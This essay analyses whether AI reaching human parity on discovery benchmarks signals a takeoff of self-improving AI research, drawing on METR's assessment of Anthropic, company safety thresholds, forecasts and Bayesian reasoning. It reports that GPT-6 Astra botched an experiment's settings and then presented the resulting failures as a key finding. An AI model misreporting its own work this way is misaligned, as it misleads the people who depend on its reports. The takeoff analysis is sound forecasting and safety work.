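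METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Anthropic says its staff can't review code as fast as Claude now writes it, but a company can work around that bottleneck by hiring reviewers or automating more of the checking.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's understanding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that this could soon change. METR did not find AI building its own successor. The faster research it measured was done by people and AI together.

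### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are also missing, so outsiders can examine the 1.9 figure much more closely than the 80% figure.

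Publishing the redacted evidence in full might not end the argument, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and later declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

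METR nonetheless criticized Anthropic, concluding that its public risk report of August understated the acceleration. In that report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. This criticism is some reason to trust METR's judgement about the evidence nobody else can see.

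### A list of the tasks in AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of more than sixty tasks to show which parts of AI research still need people, which neither lines of code nor an index of benchmarks can show. The list is modelled on a US database that economists use to break occupations into tasks. Its six categories follow the research process. The category for running systems, for example, covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping finished models available to users.

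Epoch AI rated each task by how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasionally convenient, but the work is done as before |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, with a person supervising |
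| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, and it doesn't know which tasks AI must take over before an intelligence explosion could begin. An average rating could therefore mislead. If AI did 59 tasks alone and couldn't do the sixtieth, the average would be close to 5, but research might still move only as fast as the people doing that one task. Some tasks may also disappear, since AI systems might not need the summaries that human colleagues write for each other.

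The list would be most useful if companies regularly measured how much AI helps with each task. They could survey researchers or sort records of AI use by task. Over time, the results could show whether AI was only getting faster at writing code or was also taking over decisions such as which experiment to run next.

### When a company's own safety rules apply

AI companies publish frameworks for deciding when a model's abilities call for stronger precautions. According to Cotra, the threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI. The rows below for OpenAI and Google DeepMind give their 2025 frameworks, which the companies may have revised since.

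| Framework | Threshold for AI R&D | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress twice as fast as the earlier record, plausibly because of AI | Observed or expected pace, and judgement about the cause |
| OpenAI, 2025, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Expert judgement of ability |
| OpenAI, 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Judgement of ability, or observed pace |
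| Google DeepMind, 2025, acceleration | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Observed pace |
| Google DeepMind, 2025, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Judgement of ability and cost |

Companies use benchmarks to judge whether a model is near one of these thresholds, although the thresholds themselves are not benchmark scores. That judgment is getting harder to make. In August, Anthropic became less confident that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models (Benzinga, 2026).

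A threshold based on pace more directly measures what matters, but a company may not recognize that it has crossed the threshold until after the acceleration has begun. People can also disagree about how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR's central estimate puts Anthropic almost exactly at its threshold, but if Tadepalli is right, AI caused less than half of the increase. Cotra nevertheless thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

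In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Which came first

The acceleration that METR measured began before any model matched the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, and even before the benchmark existed:

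| Date | Pace of AI progress | Discovery benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Epoch AI's index begins rising 90% faster | – |
| October 2025 | Start of the period in which Anthropic's pace about doubles | – |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's research staff report a fourfold gain in output | ARC-AGI-3 appears, and the best model scores 0.5% |
| July–August 2026 | Anthropic privately estimates a speedup just below 2 | Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 and wins 50 of 70 games on DiG-bench |
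| September 2026 | METR's assessment is under way | GPT-6 Astra matches the ARC-AGI-3 baseline |
| Mid-2027 | – | Clark's forecast for parity on DiG-bench |

The acceleration began about 11 months before parity on ARC-AGI-3. The part due to AI may have started later, because other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Even so, Anthropic's estimate had nearly reached 2 by August, before any model had matched the human baseline in ARC Prize's tests.

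The date of parity is uncertain because it depends on the harness. With the Schema harness, Claude Fable 5, which is older than GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.2% on the public games. Anthropic may also have had internal models that would have done better than its released ones. The two columns also mostly cover different companies, since METR studied Anthropic but OpenAI's model reached parity.

This sequence is evidence that a company can come close to doubling its pace while no publicly tested model has reached parity on ARC-AGI-3. The ability to discover hidden rules may still have contributed, because an ability can be useful in research long before it equals a person's. The sequence also doesn't refute Clark's forecast, which concerns a different benchmark and a self-improvement process that METR did not find. To learn whether parity reliably comes before or after a change of pace, researchers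 would need dated estimates of pace from several companies and their internal models' scores on the same discovery benchmark.

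## How much parity tells us about takeoff

Researchers have too few cases of parity to say how often takeoff follows it. If a model matches people on DiG-bench, that is only evidence about takeoff, and readers still have to judge how far it should change their minds. Clark reasons in much the same way about Faraday, which is covered in the same newsletter as the DiG-bench forecast. Faraday is a small model that directs a coding agent as it tries to fill in results missing from published papers. Clark wrote that the better AI gets at this kind of work, the more likely it is that AI will soon be able to build itself.

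Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a takeoff is near, and that models would reach parity in 95% of cases where one is. If models would also reach parity in 60% of cases where no takeoff is near, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. Seeing parity then raises the odds from 1/9 to about 0.18, a probability of 15%. If models would reach parity in only 10% of cases where no takeoff is near, the ratio is 9.5 and the probability rises to 51%.

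| Chance of parity when no takeoff is near | Likelihood ratio | Belief if models reach parity | Belief if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 15% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 3.2 | 26% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 51% | 0.6% |

Raising the 95% to 100% would hardly change the third column. Almost everything depends on how often parity comes without a takeoff.

Failure to reach parity would be strong evidence against a takeoff, as the last column suggests, only if a takeoff requires this ability, and Clark's May essay describes one that doesn't. If models reached parity in 70% of cases where a takeoff is near and 60% of cases where it isn't, parity would raise the probability of a near takeoff from 10% to only 11.5%, and its absence would lower it to 7.7%.

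### Four ways automation could go

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on automated AI R&D for researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four pictures of the future that participants had in mind, often without realizing that others had a different one:

- **Explosion.** AI takes over more and more of the research, and the boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond.
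- **Fizzle.** AI takes over the research in the same way, but each round of improvements is too small to drive the next, and capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI never learns to do some parts of the work, such as devising whole research programmes, and people doing those parts set the pace.
- **Expanding pie.** People keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research may go very fast, but people stay at the centre of it.

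A model could match people on DiG-bench in all four scenarios. Parity would probably come sooner in an explosion, and a fizzle might happen before models reach parity, so the likelihood ratio is above 1. But in three of the four scenarios, parity is possible without self-sustaining acceleration, so a ratio as high as 9.5 is hard to defend.

Later evidence may not settle the matter either, because people can interpret the same result differently. When a model has trouble using a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame the software around the model. When AI automates more tasks, people who expect fast progress see momentum, while sceptics reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Toner and colleagues conclude that an explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

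### Is discovery the last thing missing?

The best argument for treating parity as a strong signal of takeoff is that AI can already do most of the work in AI R&D other than discovery. If discovery is one of the few remaining bottlenecks, as Battleday and colleagues believe, a model that gains this ability has nearly all the abilities needed for AI R&D, so parity would rarely occur without a takeoff.

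GPT-6 Astra is a useful test of this argument because it matched the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 and won nearly all of DiG-bench's public games. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that Epoch AI had Astra run on other models. Astra set the limit on their output length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

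Anything odd on the screen in a DiG-bench game is a clue to the rules, whereas an odd result in research may come from the researcher's own mistake. DiG-bench therefore gives a player little practice in telling real clues from mistakes. This was a single error, but agents also drew conclusions from bad experiments in the shadow evaluations and InnovationEval. Discovery in games therefore doesn't seem to be the last ability AI is missing, or even to include everything that discovery requires.

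Another argument that parity signals takeoff is that AI is quickly mastering new tests. ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months. A model that still lacks some research skills when it reaches parity may soon gain them.

That is a good reason to expect rapid progress in general, but a weaker reason to pay special attention to parity on DiG-bench. If AI quickly matches human performance on puzzle games whether or not a takeoff is near, matching it on one more game benchmark does little to distinguish the two cases.

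### Forecasts that point to 2027

Several forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research at about the time Clark expects parity. On 9 November Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away, though he said the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could still appear. He also quoted Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

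The AI Futures Project, which published the takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, went further the next day. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

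The group compared several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate of the current acceleration | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each point on a capabilities index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's R&D is automated | Late 2027 |
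| Trend in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods use data from Anthropic or METR's estimate of the company's progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The February date moves later when the group also requires the model to match its estimate for May 2026.

None of the methods extrapolates a score on a discovery benchmark. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before changed the group's mind more than anything else. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Such surprising evidence should change a forecast a great deal if it is correct, but it is much weaker if Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

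The group's forecast dates have moved a lot within a year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By November, the group expected the more demanding researcher milestone to come before mid-2028.

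The group's earlier scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Yet by the group's reading of METR's report, AI's contribution to the pace of progress is now five months ahead of the same scenario. Both findings can be true because they measure different things, but forecasts that depend this much on the choice of measure can easily be off by a year or more.

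If the group and Todd are right about 2027, AI would reach parity on DiG-bench at about the same time as the takeoff, so parity would give nobody time to prepare.

### Work that is easy to check

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to make AI systems faster and cheaper, because a computer can check such improvements, but they don't expect skill at such verifiable tasks to lead to broad RSI. DiG-bench games are also verifiable, so on this view parity without a takeoff should be common.

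They also expect bottlenecks that nobody has recognized yet. Companies didn't know how important good training environments were until they began to rely on them, and few people thought about power supplies for data centres before spending reached hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a fair lesson from history, but it's hard to test. METR's failure to find an obvious bottleneck at Anthropic can't refute it, because an unrecognized bottleneck wouldn't be obvious.

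The best reply is Clark's view that scaling and repairing existing systems may be enough. METR's estimate gives this view some support, since Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while agents were still failing tests of open-ended research. The estimate doesn't show how far scaling and repair can go without people choosing the direction.

In a November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how quickly people and organizations change will determine how quickly it has effects. This argument is more persuasive for hospitals, courts and factories than for RSI, because an AI company can rearrange its own work in weeks and its staff are usually the first to use a new model.

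Hong and colleagues give a more practical reason for caution. They say that benchmarks make AI look closer to doing real jobs than it is, partly because designers choose tasks that are easy to grade and partly because companies sometimes train models for the test. So they tried six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, and met 65% of the requirements on average.

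Epoch would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Epoch is one small organization with its own standards, so the 65% may not apply elsewhere. But the models' weak points were similar to those in the shadow evaluations.

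### A score gives an order, not a distance

Even a sound test can't show how much a model has improved. If one student gets six answers right out of ten and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not 50% better. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the same is true of AI benchmarks. A higher score usually indicates a better model, but nobody knows how much better, because no scale exists on which each extra point represents the same gain in ability.

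The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt at such a scale. It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With α = 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, a model level with it scores 50%, and models one and two units above it score 73% and 88%. A rise from 27% to 50% therefore counts as the same gain in capability on the index as a rise from 73% to 88%. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the data just as well but would give different distances.

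On this curve, a score of 100% would require infinite capability. A model that wins all 70 games on DiG-bench has exceeded what the test can measure. It could be barely good enough for these games or good enough for much harder discoveries.

Lewis also warns that designers fit benchmarks to existing models. Battleday and colleagues openly calibrated DiG-bench's difficulty to the best current models, looking for games that those models could almost win. This makes the test good at ranking models, but a fairly small improvement could let a model win many more games at once. Steep climbs in scores on such a benchmark should therefore be common even without a takeoff.

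If a model wins at least as many games as a named group of people under the same conditions, it has matched them at those games. Judging this requires only ranking the scores, so the scale doesn't matter. But Clark's forecast also assumes that parity is close to the point where AI can improve itself, and the score doesn't support that assumption.

The objection also applies to some of the evidence *for* a takeoff. METR's public estimate that progress is twice as fast rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the same index, and the estimate means little unless each point on that index represents the same gain. The evidence Anthropic redacted may not have this weakness.

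### Parity that came early

Clark expected parity by the middle of 2027, but GPT-6 Astra had already won nearly all of the public games by September 2026. If the private games are as hard as the public ones, the model has nearly reached parity, several months earlier than Clark expected.

One reading is that a takeoff will come early too. If parity and RSI depend on the same progress, faster progress towards one should bring the other closer. The autumn's news fits this reading. METR reported its twofold estimate, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, and Clark began to favour 2027 over 2028.

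Alternatively, the early result may make parity a weaker sign of takeoff. Clark chose parity because it seemed to require something close to creativity, which AI research also needs. Models then got most of the way to parity within weeks of the forecast, while people still had to direct the research. That suggests the games were easier than they looked, or depended less on the abilities that research requires.

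The evidence favours the second reading for DiG-bench. There are good reasons to expect faster AI progress, but they come from measurements inside a company, where the acceleration began long before any model came near parity. The models that nearly matched people at the games still fell short at ordinary research work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that neither of those newer models met Epoch's standard for its employees, although they led its capabilities index. However, only three months have passed since Astra's results, so a takeoff that follows parity by a year would not yet be visible.

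Parity in 2027 would also be weak evidence of a takeoff, because it is already expected. If a forecaster is 95% sure that parity will come, Bayes' rule means that its arrival can raise their belief in a takeoff to at most the old belief divided by 0.95. A 10% belief could rise to about 10.5%. Forecasters should have updated in September, when the result was still a surprise.

DiG-bench parity is therefore a poor leading indicator of takeoff. Even if no takeoff is near, the chance of seeing parity is probably closer to 60% than to 10%, so parity justifies only a small increase in the probability that takeoff is near. Testing models on the 49 private games could change the estimate of how well they discover rules, but it would provide little evidence about whether that skill carries over to AI R&D.

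### Mathematics and transformative capability

Parity might still signal a broader transformation of science or the economy. Mathematics is the best place to check, because AI has already changed it.

AI began to change mathematics before it reached human parity on puzzle games, and this is the biggest change in any science so far. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, when no public model that Zeng and colleagues list had scored above 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. Claude Fable 5 helped to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, though it scored only about 20% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in that harness and was still well below the human baseline when given coding tools.

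Most of the solutions came after Astra reached parity in September, so stronger models may well have caused both. But mathematics needs no laboratory, so other sciences may not change as quickly.

According to Toner and colleagues, how readily such success spreads will depend on sample efficiency, or how much a system can learn from a little data, and on how far a field relies on experiments done in sequence, where each result shapes the next. If each test on living cells takes two weeks and a problem needs 20 tests in a row, the work takes 40 weeks however fast the researcher thinks. A researcher who chooses tests well enough to need only ten would finish in 20 weeks.

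ARC-AGI-3 rewards something like the skill of choosing experiments, so parity on it is a reasonable sign that AI could help laboratory scientists choose theirs, but not that AI could make cells grow faster or get a drug approved.

The quality of finished work probably matters more for the economy. A report that meets 65% of its requirements still needs a person to find and fix the faults. Epoch handed over one task, making basic charts, once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Other jobs may follow the same pattern, where the benefits stay modest for a long time and then change suddenly when the work no longer needs correcting. Parity at games gives little idea of when that will happen.

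### What a better indicator would need

A better indicator would test abilities that AI is unlikely to have unless a takeoff is close. Toner and colleagues describe AI R&D as a ladder that rises from engineering to running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, which InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations have since begun to cover. Models may reach the top only shortly before full automation, so Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long models take to move from each rung to the next.

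The indicator should also cover long projects that require a system to build on what it has learned. After about 2,600 actions in the exploration game MazeBench, GPT-6 Astra, running in the Schema harness, worked out how ice behaves. It used the rule in a new maze some 25,000 actions later. In 36 hours it collected 33 gems, compared with a median of 29 for the 50 best human players. This test is longer than a DiG-bench game and has a more clearly stated human baseline, although its fixed rules make it unlike research, where goals often change.

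The benchmark's designers should take the tasks from records of real research, and choose them before seeing which ones current models fail. Otherwise the score will partly reflect the choice of tasks, as Lewis warns. Some tasks should have no automatic check, even though paying experts to grade them is slow and expensive.

The results should be in units with practical meaning, such as money or researchers' time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, came to prefer such a measure over METR's time horizons because nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to automate coding. They estimate how many times faster AI makes software engineers, subtract 1 to get the gain, and extrapolate its doublings. If engineers now work at twice their old speed, the next three doublings of the gain would bring them to 3, 5 and 9 times that old speed. The weakness is that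 the estimates often rely on engineers' self-reports.

Companies could check any such test against their own research. Toner and colleagues propose tracking the share of computing power that goes to experiments designed mainly by AI, and the share of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. These figures measure RSI more directly than any benchmark score does, but they change only after a company has begun to rely on its models. A benchmark that reliably rose before these figures did, at several companies, would be a leading indicator.

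Finally, people who disagree about takeoff should say beforehand how likely each result would be if takeoff were near and if it were not, so that neither side can explain the result away later. For example, they might agree that agents would have a 60% chance of passing most shadow evaluations if takeoff were near and a 5% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio would then be 12, and a pass would raise the probability of a near takeoff from 10% to 57%.
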